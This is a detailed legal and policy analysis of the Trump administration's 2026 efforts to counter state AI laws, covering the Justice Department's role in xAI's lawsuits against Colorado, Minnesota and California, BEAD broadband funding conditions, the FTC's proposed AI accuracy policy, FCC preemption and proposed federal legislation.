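It is harder for the federal government to sue to protect other people's constitutional rights. In 1980 a federal appeals court dismissed a Justice Department case against Philadelphia over police brutality, because Congress had not authorised the department to sue over violations of residents' Fourteenth Amendment rights. Congress later passed a statute allowing such suits in police cases. When the department sued Texas over its abortion law in 2021, the Supreme Court could have clarified the government's powers, but it dismissed that part of the dispute without deciding it.

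The Civil Rights Act of 1964 provides a way around this problem for equal protection claims. It lets the attorney general intervene in an existing case about the denial of equal protection because of race, sex, religion or national origin, after certifying that the case is "of general public importance". The acting attorney general did this in the Colorado case. The statute requires someone else to have sued first, which may help explain why the department joined xAI's case instead of starting its own. It also does not cover free speech or commerce claims. To defend developers' First Amendment rights, the department can file a statement of interest in a company's case, but a lawsuit of its own would be vulnerable to a motion to dismiss.

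### A worked example: California's safety framework

California's SB 53 is a useful test because commentators expected the administration to challenge it. The law requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework (quoted in IAPP, *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*). McGuireWoods (2025) places this duty in section 22757.12 of the state's business code. The developer must explain its approach to catastrophic risk and how it protects the model from theft.

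**Commerce.** The duty applies equally to developers from every state. Several of the largest, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have their headquarters in California, so the state could hardly have designed it to protect local companies from out-of-state competitors. A federal lawyer would probably quote Newsom's signing statement. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that he hoped the law would shape AI policy "beyond our borders". After *Ross*, however, influence on other states is not enough to invalidate a law.

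The remaining argument, under the balancing test, would probably fail. The burden is mostly the cost of preparing a document and following it, and Bullock noted that every frontier developer already published something similar. The safety benefit is uncertain, but a judge could conclude that the cost is not "clearly excessive" without finding the benefit large. A developer cannot easily write a separate framework for California, but one document can probably satisfy California, New York and Illinois.

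A preemption claim currently has no federal law to support it, though a new statute could change that immediately. No federal statute or regulation requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework or gives them a right not to. The voluntary accord that companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is not federal law. McGuireWoods also observed that SB 53 leaves room to align with future federal standards.

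Free speech is the argument California has most to worry about. Much of the framework that SB 53 requires is factual, such as who reviews a model before release and which tests the company runs. Customers can use those facts to compare models, which helps the state argue that they are commercial speech. But a framework is not an advertisement, and deciding what level of risk counts as catastrophic requires judgment. A challenger would compare the framework with the children's safety assessments that the Ninth Circuit blocked. The challenger could also argue that SB 53 does more than make companies disclose existing policies, since a company without a framework has to write one.

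California's best answer is that SB 53 sets no particular standard and does not tell a developer what to conclude. A developer may write that a risk is small and explain why. The risk of a model helping someone build a biological weapon is also less politically charged than hate speech, although people in the AI industry disagree about its size. The law lets developers redact trade secrets, which weakens any Fifth Amendment claim like xAI's.

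The duty would very likely survive under the *Zauderer* test and would have a fair chance under *Central Hudson*, but under strict scrutiny it would be at serious risk of being struck down. A court might also uphold the requirement that a company describe its procedures while blocking any section that demands an opinion. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists other duties, including sending risk assessments to the state's emergency office. These duties are not automatically safer from challenge because the public does not see the assessments, since those in the children's case also went only to state officials.

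**Equal protection.** The argument that the Justice Department used in Colorado would quickly fail against the framework duty, which does not mention race or sex and does not require companies to consider either. The law does treat companies differently according to their computing power and revenue, but courts uphold such economic distinctions if they have any rational basis.

The free speech claim would therefore be the department's most promising argument, though its right to sue on that claim is doubtful. It would do better to wait for a developer to sue, as it did with xAI in Minnesota. But OpenAI now wants a stronger SB 53, and a company that already publishes a framework has little to gain from challenging a requirement to publish one.

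## The cases the Justice Department has entered

By early December 2026, the Justice Department had taken part in two lawsuits over state AI laws, both filed by xAI. In April it intervened against Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and in August it filed a statement of interest in the case over Minnesota's "nudify" ban. xAI has also sued California, but the department has no known role in that case. The United States is not known to have filed a lawsuit of its own against a state AI law.

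The department commits itself most when it starts a lawsuit. It picks the state law, the court and the claims, and must show that it has a right to sue. It can intervene only in a case someone else has started, but it can then ask for its own injunction and appeal if it loses. A statement of interest commits it to very little. The department gives its opinion on a dispute between others, and the judge can ignore that opinion. The department asks for no remedy and cannot appeal.

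| | Colorado | Minnesota | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | SB 24-205, the 2024 AI Act | HF 1606, the "nudify" ban | AB 2013, on training data |
| xAI sued | April 9, 2026 | July 27, 2026 | December 2025 |
| xAI's main claims | Free speech, commerce, vagueness, equal protection | Free speech | Free speech, trade secrets |
| Federal role | Intervened on April 24 | Statement of interest on August 18 | None known |
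| Preliminary injunction | No ruling; the parties agreed to a pause | The district court refused it; the appeals court blocked enforcement during the appeal | The district court refused it |
| Latest known position | Paused, with no new motion by mid-November | On appeal | On appeal |

### Colorado: a pause that both sides wanted

xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in the federal district court in Denver, less than three months before the AI Act was due to take effect. The company made six constitutional claims, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, which reproduces the court's docket. It asked for a declaration that the act was invalid and an injunction to stop Weiser enforcing it against the company.

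xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* describes AI systems as "promising instruments of enlightenment and free expression". The company argued that the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination would compel it to redesign or retrain Grok, its chatbot, to match the state's view of fairness. It also objected that the act covered any system affecting even one Colorado resident, wherever the developer had built it, and could force a company to retrain a model for the whole country. Barnes & Thornburg summarised two further claims. One was that terms such as "reasonable care" were too vague for a company to know what the law required. The other was that the act's exemption for AI that increases diversity violated equal protection.

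The equal protection claim allowed the Justice Department to join the case. On April 24, the department asked to intervene under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico agreed the same day. The act gives the government an unconditional right to join such a case, so Domenico had little to check beyond the attorney general's certificate and the timing of the request. Weiser did not oppose the request. The quick approval therefore does not show what Domenico thought of the department's argument.

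The law firm Proskauer thought this was the first time the government had tried to invalidate a state AI law since the December order. AI Law Wiki (2026) reports that the department filed only a statement of interest on April 24 and became a party on May 5, but the docket shows it was a party from the first day.

In its own complaint, the department made only two claims, both under equal protection. One challenged the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and the other challenged the diversity exemption. The department objected that companies would have to correct unequal results "without any judicial finding of unlawfulness".

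It is unclear how much the AI Litigation Task Force had to do with this. Jenner & Block pointed out that the Justice Department's (2026) announcement did not mention the task force. In the announcement, the department quoted Harmeet Dhillon, the head of the Civil Rights Division, who called it illegal to make AI companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The attorney general had not included Dhillon's division when naming offices to the task force in January. But the department also quoted the head of the Civil Division, which is part of the task force.

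### What the April 27 order did

Three days after the department joined the case, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung temporarily barred Weiser from enforcing the act. NTD's *Judge Blocks Enforcement of Colorado's New AI Law* (2026) presented the order as a judge stopping the state, while MLex's *Colorado AG's agreement to pause enforcement of state AI law* (2026) described the judge as approving a pause Weiser had already accepted.

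MLex was right. xAI and Weiser jointly asked for the pause on April 24. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that the Justice Department joined them in a revised request the same day. Chung granted the revised request. In his two-page *Minute Order* (Chung, 2026), he applied a test for pausing a lawsuit. He did not consider whether xAI was likely to win, which a judge must consider before granting a preliminary injunction. NTD's headline was accurate only in that the order forbids enforcement.

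Weiser gave up very little by agreeing to the pause. According to Proskauer, the parties told the court that he did not intend to write rules under the act until the legislative session ended, because lawmakers were trying to amend it. He also did not intend to enforce the act until the rules were finished. Both he and Governor Polis had expressed reservations about the act, so neither had much reason to fight for an early start. The department probably deserves little credit for the pause, since xAI and Weiser had submitted the first version without the department.

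Under the order, Weiser may not investigate violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction, which xAI has yet to request. A company that breaks the law during that period is therefore safe from the attorney general even if xAI later loses. Jenner & Block described this as an agreement not to enforce the act against xAI, but the order's wording is not limited to xAI.

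### What remained after Colorado replaced the act

SB 26-189, which replaced the act in May, dropped both provisions that the Justice Department had sued over, and neither had taken effect. Federal courts decide only live disputes, so a judge would probably dismiss the claims unless the department rewrote them.

The pause continued after the act was replaced, because the order also covers any law "replacing or amending" it that Colorado enacted in the same session. Once the state adopts final rules, xAI has 28 days to request a preliminary injunction, and it can amend its complaint to challenge the new law. The attorney general can then act only on violations that occur more than 14 days after the court's ruling. Since his office writes the rules, Colorado largely controls when this sequence begins. If the court has not ruled when SB 26-189 starts to apply in January 2027, the attorney general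 cannot enforce it at that point.

By mid-November, the docket showed almost no activity since April apart from a lawyer's withdrawal in October. xAI had not filed a motion or an amended complaint, which suggests the state had not finished its rules. No judge had ruled on any of the constitutional claims.

xAI could still find something to challenge in the new law. It might argue that the duties to document AI systems and explain decisions compel speech, or that the definition of a covered system is too vague. The Justice Department would have a harder time, because a duty to inform people and review decisions does not push a company to equalise results by race or sex.

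### Minnesota: xAI's case against the "nudify" ban

Minnesota has defended its ban on "nudify" tools much harder than Colorado defended its own law. xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, five days before the ban took effect on August 1. Legislators had passed the ban by 197 votes to 1, and companies that break it face penalties of up to $500,000 per violation.

xAI claims that the ban violates the First Amendment because it is too broad and restricts images for their content. Its lawyer, Robert Dunn, told the court that the ban had no exceptions for consent, art or parody. "The state would punish xAI for allowing a user to nudify themselves," he argued, as quoted in The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*. The company also objects that it could be liable for an image it had tried to prevent, and points out that its own policies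 already forbid nude images of real people without their consent.

Janine Kimble, an assistant attorney general, replied for the state that xAI was still reporting tens of thousands of users who created such images. She argued that terms of service were not enough because they work only after someone has seen an image and reported it. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office wrote in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* that legislatures "are not powerless to stop the tools" behind the images.

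xAI first asked for a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure that would have kept the ban from applying to the company while the judge considered a longer injunction. Judge Donovan Frank refused on July 31. In his *Order* (Frank, 2026), he noted that xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the ban, which suggested that the harm was not immediate. He had also told the two sides to discuss keeping things as they were until he could hear the case on a normal schedule. That could have led to a pause like Colorado's, but they failed to agree.

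### What the department argued in Minnesota

The Justice Department filed its statement of interest on August 18, the day before the hearing. Stanley Woodward signed it. As associate attorney general, he is vice chair of the AI Litigation Task Force, so the link to the December order is clearer here than in Colorado. The department did not explicitly ask the judge to grant the injunction, according to Gizmodo's *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI’s Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification Ban*.

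The department mainly compared Minnesota's ban with federal law. It argued that Congress had already dealt with the same abuse in statutes including the Take It Down Act and the PROTECT Act, an earlier law on sexual exploitation of children. Those statutes have limits that Minnesota's ban lacks. They cover only people who act knowingly, make an exception for matters of public concern, and apply to images of adults only where the adult has not consented.

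The department also objected to the ban's definition of an "intimate part", which includes the breast and the inner thigh. It argued that the ban, unlike federal law, would cover an AI-generated image of "a shirtless man in a swimming pool", according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

The department also made a policy argument in the statement, citing the December order and calling for one national standard instead of "50 discordant state ones". It wrote that the United States was in a race with its adversaries over AI, and that states "must be careful not to impose excessive measures" that hold back the country's security and economy.

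A state law can be stricter than a federal one and still be valid. To win on preemption, the department would have to show that Congress meant its own limits to be the maximum, and published accounts of the department's statement do not mention such a claim. The comparison with federal law is more useful for xAI's free speech claim. If Congress could address the same abuse with a narrower law, a judge applying strict scrutiny might ask why Minnesota could not. The swimming pool example is weaker, because a court could avoid the problem by reading "breast" to exclude a man's chest.

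### The promise about child safety laws

The administration had promised to leave child safety laws alone, and there is a strong case that Minnesota's ban is one. Rep. Jess Hanson, its House sponsor, called it "a law designed to protect children from sexual exploitation" in the Minnesota House's *Rep. Jess Hanson blasts Elon Musk’s challenge of Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). Ellison's office cites an estimate that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to depict children.

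The department wrote that it shared Minnesota's goal of fighting sexual abuse imagery, and the objections about consent and the shirtless man concern adults. Federal law already prohibits sexual images of children. But the ban covers images of both adults and children under a single rule, and xAI had asked the court to stop all enforcement of the ban against the company. None of the reports on the department's statement mentions a request to keep the ban in force for images of children.

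The department acted against the spirit of the promise but broke no written rule, because the December order's child safety exception covers only the recommendation to Congress. Other states with child safety laws now have reason to doubt that the administration will leave them alone if a company sues.

### The rulings in September and October

Frank refused a preliminary injunction on September 4. He found that the balance of harms and the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State", according to *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). He again counted xAI's delay against it, writing that a company that "genuinely feared irreparable harm" would have acted sooner.

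eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* reported that he also considered changes xAI had made to Grok after the ban took effect. Presumably, he did so because a company that has already adapted has less need of urgent help. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) reports that he left the First Amendment question open, so the ruling did not test the department's comparison with federal law.

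xAI appealed the same day. On October 2, the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, stopped enforcement while it considers the appeal, as Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported. Unlike the Colorado pause, this was a real defeat for a state that had fought the request.

The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), which cites CBS Minnesota. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the free speech argument, the federal statement or the size of the possible penalties persuaded the judges. The order may protect only xAI, because the company had asked Frank to stop enforcement against itself. Headlines such as CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*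 give the impression that the law is on hold for everyone.

No decision on the appeal is known. Ellison has also asked Frank to dismiss the case, arguing that xAI has no standing and that the ban is constitutional. Frank postponed that question in September at both sides' request.

### California: a court that looked at the evidence

Of the three district courts, only the one in California has considered whether xAI was likely to win. PPC Land reported that in early March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013, the law on disclosing training data, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. He criticised the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" about the AI industry (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026).

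To answer that criticism and prove that the law exposes valuable secrets, xAI would have to describe its data in some detail and explain how disclosure would harm the company. But it is suing partly to keep that information private. A court can let a company file sensitive evidence under seal. The Justice Department would also have to give specifics if it claimed that a state law burdened interstate commerce.

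No ruling on xAI's appeal is known, and there is no sign that the Justice Department has filed anything in the case. Jenner & Block's April note discussed where the government might act next and mentioned the California case only as xAI's own lawsuit. The department's absence is slightly surprising, since the December order criticizes laws that force AI developers to disclose information. The department may have judged the case unpromising after Bernal's ruling.

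### Why the United States has not sued on its own

The department has been much quicker to sue states on other subjects. It has challenged more than two dozen state laws that offer in-state tuition to unauthorised immigrants (Law360, *DOJ Sues DC, 3 More States Over Immigrant In-State Tuition*). In July 2026, it sued Virginia and California over their gun laws (CBS News, *Justice Department sues Virginia, California over gun laws*).

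The department is willing to sue states, so the better explanation for its approach to AI is that it has less law to work with. In the tuition cases it can point to a 1996 federal statute that restricts such benefits, and in the gun cases to the Second Amendment. It has no comparable statute for AI, and joining xAI's cases let it avoid some of the doubts about its own right to sue.

This also means that a company decides which state laws the department can oppose in court, and when. The company's mistakes can hurt the department too, as xAI's late start did in Minnesota.

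The choice of company has also drawn attention. In June, the department tried to help xAI in a lawsuit unrelated to state AI laws. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and other groups had sued under the Clean Air Act over gas turbines that power an xAI data center in Mississippi. The department asked to intervene and have the case dismissed, according to *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit* (Daly and Condon, 2026). The department relied on Mississippi's decision that the turbines needed no permit, so in that case it was defending a state's judgment.

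One possible explanation for this pattern is that Musk was the largest donor to Trump's presidential campaign. Another is that xAI sued three states over AI laws in about eight months, and the department can only intervene or file a statement where somebody has already sued. Both may be true. A federal filing in support of a different developer would help distinguish between them, but none is known.

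In June, the Associated Press found no sign that the administration had carried out its threat to sue. It overlooked the Colorado case, probably because the Justice Department had joined that case but not started it. By June the case had been at a standstill for seven weeks, and Colorado had already replaced the law at issue.

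## Pressure through broadband money and federal agencies

No state appears to have lost federal money because of an AI law. The December order's funding threat remains, because about $21 billion in broadband money was left over after states planned their networks, and the Commerce Department has not ruled out tying that money to their AI laws. The order also asked the FTC and the FCC to look for federal rules that could override state ones. The FTC has proposed a legal theory, while the FCC has done little more than promise to start.

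### How broadband money reaches a state

Congress created BEAD in the 2021 infrastructure law, gave it $42.45 billion and wrote the formula for dividing the money. Each state gets at least $100 million, and most of the remaining money is divided according to how many homes and businesses in each state lack adequate internet service. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency in charge, calculates each state's share and reviews its plans. The state runs a competition among internet providers and sends NTIA a final proposal listing the winners. Once NTIA and a second Commerce agency approve the proposal, the state can pay the providers to build the networks.

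Congress expected some states to have money left after construction. Those states could spend it on training, workforce development and helping people get online, according to NTIA's *Biden-Harris Administration Approves California's Internet for All Initial Proposal*.

That surplus grew much larger in 2025. In June the Trump administration made states favour the cheapest technology over fiber optic cable, which cut construction costs. It also withdrew approval for all non-deployment spending, including some projects already under way, according to a news report that longform.social reposted. By April 2026 the agency expected to save $21 billion, almost half the program's budget (NTIA's *BroadbandUSA Monthly Newsletter* (2026)). The administration's cost-cutting therefore produced much of the money it could now withhold.

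Since the order's AI condition covers only this surplus, a state with an "onerous" AI law could still build its networks.

### California as an example

California's allocation was about $1.86 billion, according to the CPUC, the state utilities commission that manages the program there. NTIA approved $1.42 billion of it to connect 270,571 locations, Fierce Network reported. That leaves about $440 million, or roughly a quarter of the allocation, though the state's administrative costs may reduce the amount available.

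The second round of construction that NTIA announced on September 3, 2026, will use some of the surplus. According to the law firm Lerman Senter, NTIA will cap each state's funding based on the average cost per location in its approved plan and the number of new locations. California's average is about $5,250. If the state found 10,000 more eligible locations, it could spend about $52 million on them, leaving roughly $390 million.

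The second round weakens the AI threat a little, because the order's condition can't restrict money once it is spent on construction. Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) mentions no AI condition on the new round.

California has already faced a similar choice over its broadband construction money. In November it accepted about $1.4 billion while disputing the conditions attached (Neenan, 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*). Consumer advocates had urged the state to refuse, fearing that the conditions would in effect nullify its net neutrality law, which stops internet providers from favouring certain traffic. A letter from the utilities commission did not change NTIA's position, according to a Broadband Breakfast headline. The reported dispute was about telecommunications rules, but a state facing an AI condition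 could also take the money and argue about the terms later, at the risk that a court would treat its acceptance as agreement.

### Delay instead of a decision

NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, told a House subcommittee on June 30 that the agency had made "no final decision" on linking the money to state AI laws. She promised guidance "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reported that states were still waiting at the end of September for guidance on uses other than construction. No later guidance has been found.

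The delay affects every state, whatever its AI laws. In April, Wisconsin's Democratic governor, Tony Evers, asked NTIA to release the state's remaining share of more than $300 million (Evers (2026)). About 160 state legislators from both parties made a similar request, according to Telecompetitor. The senators who wrote in September included Republicans from Maine and Louisiana. The administration therefore has a political reason to be careful, since a dispute over AI laws could delay money its own supporters want.

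Some Democrats suspected that NTIA was already punishing particular states. California and Illinois, two of the three states Trump complained about when he signed the order, were the last to get their construction plans approved. At the June hearing, Rep. Nanette Barragán of California called that "a little hard to believe". Roth denied that anyone had told her to slow California's application or that the agency was holding the state to a different standard. Both states eventually got approval, and no evidence has emerged that their AI laws caused the delay.

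Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has said that the surplus will stay with the states, as the 2021 law provides, according to a secondhand summary, StreamingMeme's *Lutnick Agrees to Follow Statute on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*. Even if the summary is accurate, he promised only that the money would not return to the Treasury. NTIA could still refuse to release a particular state's share.

### Whether the condition would survive in court

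The leading case on grant conditions is *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). Congress had told the transportation secretary to withhold 5 percent of certain highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. The Supreme Court upheld the condition because Congress had stated it clearly, it related to safe highway travel, and the sum was too small to coerce a state.

In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), seven Supreme Court justices found that Congress had gone too far by coercing states to expand Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes. Under the Affordable Care Act, states that refused could lose all their existing Medicaid money, which could exceed 10 percent of a state's whole budget.

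An AI condition on BEAD would have the most trouble meeting the requirement of clear notice. When states joined the program in 2022, the statute contained nothing about AI laws. The Supreme Court treats a federal grant somewhat like a contract, and in *NFIB* it repeated that Congress may not surprise states with "retroactive" conditions. The administration could reply that states still need approval to spend the surplus, so NTIA would be announcing the terms before any state accepted them. But without the Commerce list, a state cannot tell whether its laws are "onerous".

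The administration also has to show that the condition relates to the purpose of the program. Roth told the subcommittee that broadband and AI have a "symbiotic relationship", which is true in general, since people need good connections to use AI services and useful services give them a reason to subscribe. The drinking age in *Dole* had a much closer connection to the grant, because young people were driving drunk on the roads the money paid for. It is hard to see how a duty to explain automated loan refusals would hinder anyone laying rural broadband cable. Still, courts have rarely struck down a grant condition only because it was unrelated to the program's purpose, so a state would be unwise to depend on this argument.

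States would probably lose if they argued that the threat to their broadband money is coercive. California's $440 million is a single payment, equal to about 0.2 percent of a general fund that exceeds $200 billion a year. In *Dole*, South Dakota stood to lose less than 0.5 percent of its budget. Wisconsin's money would be a larger share of its smaller budget, but still far below the 10 percent at stake in *NFIB*.

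All of these tests apply to conditions that Congress has imposed. Here the condition comes from the president, so a state could argue more simply that the broadband statute does not allow it. At the June hearing, Rep. Doris Matsui of California said that Congress "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI". The statute does give NTIA some discretion, since the agency checks whether a state's proposed spending is in the public interest and can approve additional uses it considers necessary for the program's goals. Those provisions give the administration its best textual argument, but they are about how a state spends the grant. Applying them to the state's laws on chatbots or hiring would be difficult.

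Congress also considered attaching an AI condition to BEAD but declined to adopt one. In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz proposed $500 million in new BEAD money for states that agreed not to regulate AI for ten years. Cantwell argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that NTIA could have used the provision to take back money already promised to states and reissue it with the AI condition attached, putting the full $42.45 billion at risk. Cruz disputed this, and the Senate then removed the moratorium. Courts treat a failed bill as weak evidence of what an earlier Congress meant, but a judge might still wonder why Cruz needed a new provision if NTIA already had the power.

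The order applies only as far as federal law allows, so if NTIA's lawyers concluded that the statute did not permit AI conditions on broadband money, the agency could comply with the order without withholding any. Until NTIA publishes a condition, a state has little to challenge in court.

### Other federal grants

The order also told agencies to consider attaching similar conditions to discretionary grants. Agencies have more freedom with these grants, but they still need authority from Congress. The closest precedents come from Trump's first term, when the Justice Department tried to make police grants depend on help with immigration enforcement. Most of the appeals courts that considered the issue rejected those conditions on a grant that Congress distributes by formula. But in 2019 the Ninth Circuit let the department give extra points to cooperative cities when they competed for a different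 policing grant.

An agency might therefore do better by favouring applicants from states without strict AI laws than by demanding that a state stop enforcing one. A condition about AI laws would also be easier to defend as related to the grant's purpose if the grant funded AI research rather than, say, road repairs. No agency is publicly known to have added such a condition.

### The FTC's deception theory

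The July 2026 proposal that Sequeira described for the news service Stateline was almost certainly the FTC's proposed policy statement on AI accuracy. The date and the criticism of Colorado both match.

The proposal relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices. It starts from the premise that people generally use AI to get accurate answers and predictions, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*. For example, a state law might make a company liable if its software for ranking job applicants puts a protected group at a disadvantage. If the company adjusts some accurate scores to narrow the gap but still advertises the software as the most accurate available, then in the FTC's view it has deceived the employers who buy the software.

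According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement*, the company could not defend itself by saying that state law required it to change the scores. The commission reasons that a state cannot require what federal law forbids, so Section 5 overrides the state law where the two conflict. The commission has to rely on an implied conflict because the FTC Act does not expressly preempt state law, as PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) notes.

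Under this theory, mistakes caused by a model's technical limits do not by themselves violate Section 5, and developers may block illegal content, according to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026). A company could still violate Section 5 by exaggerating how rarely its system makes mistakes.

The commission also accepts that a company "may be able to avert potential deception" by being truthful about the aims of its model (FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026)). This concession badly weakens the case for preemption because, as Bullock had pointed out, such disclosure would let a company comply with both state and federal law. The software company in the example would face a direct conflict only if the state prohibited it from telling employers that it adjusts the scores. The FTC could still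 argue that the state law obstructs the purpose of Section 5, but Section 5 is meant to stop companies from misleading people, and an honest explanation serves that purpose.

The word "truthful" is also hard to apply to a hiring score, because the score is a prediction and nobody can check it against a fact when the score is given. If the software learned from biased past decisions, adjusting the scores could make them more accurate.

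The FTC argued that Colorado's AI Act could push companies to suppress a correct result to avoid an unequal one. That criticism fits only the 2024 act, which the commission called "recently revised" even though the replacement had already dropped the duty at issue. The argument would better fit Illinois's rule against hiring software with discriminatory effects.

Bilal Sayyed, a former head of the FTC's policy planning office, agreed that consumers deserve to know when a system pursues goals they would not expect. But in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) found that other parts of the proposal departed significantly from the commission's established way of analysing such cases. The privacy group EPIC (2026) objected that a company does not deceive anyone by obeying a consumer protection law.

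The digital rights group EFF (2026) argued that the proposal violates the First Amendment because the commission would decide which AI outputs are accurate enough. It also warned that vague wording would let officials pressure developers informally. The free speech objection is awkward for the administration, which has itself accused states of interfering with AI outputs.

Digital Policy Alert's *Policy Statement Addressing Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists the commission as processing the public comments. On November 29, Broadband Breakfast still described the statement as proposed.

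A final version of the FTC's statement would be guidance rather than a binding rule, and courts could ignore its view on preemption. In 2009 the Supreme Court gave no weight to a similar claim by the Food and Drug Administration, which had said in the introduction to a drug labelling rule that federal law overrode state lawsuits. The statement could influence companies more than courts, because the FTC can sue companies for deception. A company facing conflicting demands from the FTC and a state might lobby the state to change its law, or use the FTC's theory as a defence when the state tries to enforce that law.

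### What the FCC was asked to do

In September 2025, before the December order, FCC chairman Brendan Carr told an industry conference that the commission was exploring whether it could block "heavy handed" state AI laws, according to Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025). That month the FCC opened an inquiry into obstacles to building wired networks and asked about state and local limits on the use of AI.

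Some companies responded by citing Section 253 of the Communications Act, PYMNTS reported. Section 253 overrides state and local rules that effectively prevent a company from providing telecommunications services. It might help a phone company if a state banned the AI software that runs the company's network. It has little to do with chatbots or hiring tools, and a group of state attorneys general told the commission that their AI laws were not "remotely related" to limiting telecommunications networks (Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down*).

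The December order instead asked for a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard for AI models. Such a standard could compete directly with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The day after the signing, Carr announced that the FCC would start the proceeding (Roy, 2025, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*). About a year into his chairmanship, he told Congress that the commission was "open-minded on where that goes", according to FedScoop.

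The FCC would first have to show that it may regulate AI developers. EPIC and two other advocacy groups argued in the September inquiry that Congress had given the FCC no power to preempt state AI rules. A 2019 decision by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., supports their argument. After the FCC had given up its authority to impose net neutrality rules on internet providers, it tried to stop states from writing their own. The court held that the FCC could not issue a blanket ban on state rules in an area where it had no power to regulate. By the same reasoning, the FCC cannot preempt state disclosure laws for AI models unless Congress has given it authority over those disclosures.

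There is no sign that the FCC has opened the proceeding. Carr does not need to wait for the missing Commerce list, because the order sets only a deadline for acting. Broadband Breakfast's November overview of federal attempts to override state AI laws listed the order, the White House's proposals for Congress and the FTC's statement, but nothing from the FCC.

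## The federal rules proposed in place of state laws

Congress could settle many of these disputes by passing a statute that overrides state AI laws. Since 2025, its members and the White House have proposed several versions, from a plain ban on state regulation to a federal safety regime that would take over most of what California, New York and Illinois now require. None had become law by early December 2026.

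### The moratorium of 2025

The first proposal put almost nothing in place of the state laws. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending package. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the moratorium would have broadly stopped states from enforcing laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. States could have kept laws that made AI easier to use. The moratorium would have covered rules on hiring software and chatbots as well as frontier models.

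Republicans put the ban in a budget package because most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and Republicans held only 53 seats. A budget reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority, but every provision must have a real effect on federal spending or revenue, and a ban on state laws alone has none. Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on $500 million in new BEAD money. In theory, a state could have kept its laws by turning down the money, though Cantwell thought existing grants were at risk too.

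Some Republicans disliked the moratorium too. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version with Cruz, then abandoned it and proposed removing the moratorium. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, because Cruz and other supporters of the moratorium voted for removal once they could see they would lose.

By November, Republican lawmakers were again seeking support for language to stop states enforcing their AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. This time they hoped to add it to the defence bill, which attracts unrelated proposals because Congress passes one every year. But the bill also needs Democratic votes in the Senate, and the final version contained no preemption clause. Supporters of preemption would probably have to offer Democrats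 some federal rules in exchange.

### The White House framework of March 2026

On March 20, 2026, the White House published the legislative recommendation the December order had requested. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Administration Releases National AI Policy Framework* lists its seven subjects as child protection, infrastructure and small business, intellectual property, free speech, innovation, the workforce, and preemption. The document is nonbinding, and *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) describes the preemption it seeks as "targeted".

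The White House asked Congress to override state laws that "impose undue burdens" or undermine the national strategy for "global AI dominance", according to Reed Smith's *Decoding the 2026 White House AI blueprint*. It is debatable how targeted this is, because the wording is hardly more precise than the word "onerous" in the December order. If Congress copied the test into a statute, judges would have to decide law by law which burdens were undue. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the White House also wanted to preempt state laws that regulate AI development. That category is clearer, and the House draft included it three months later.

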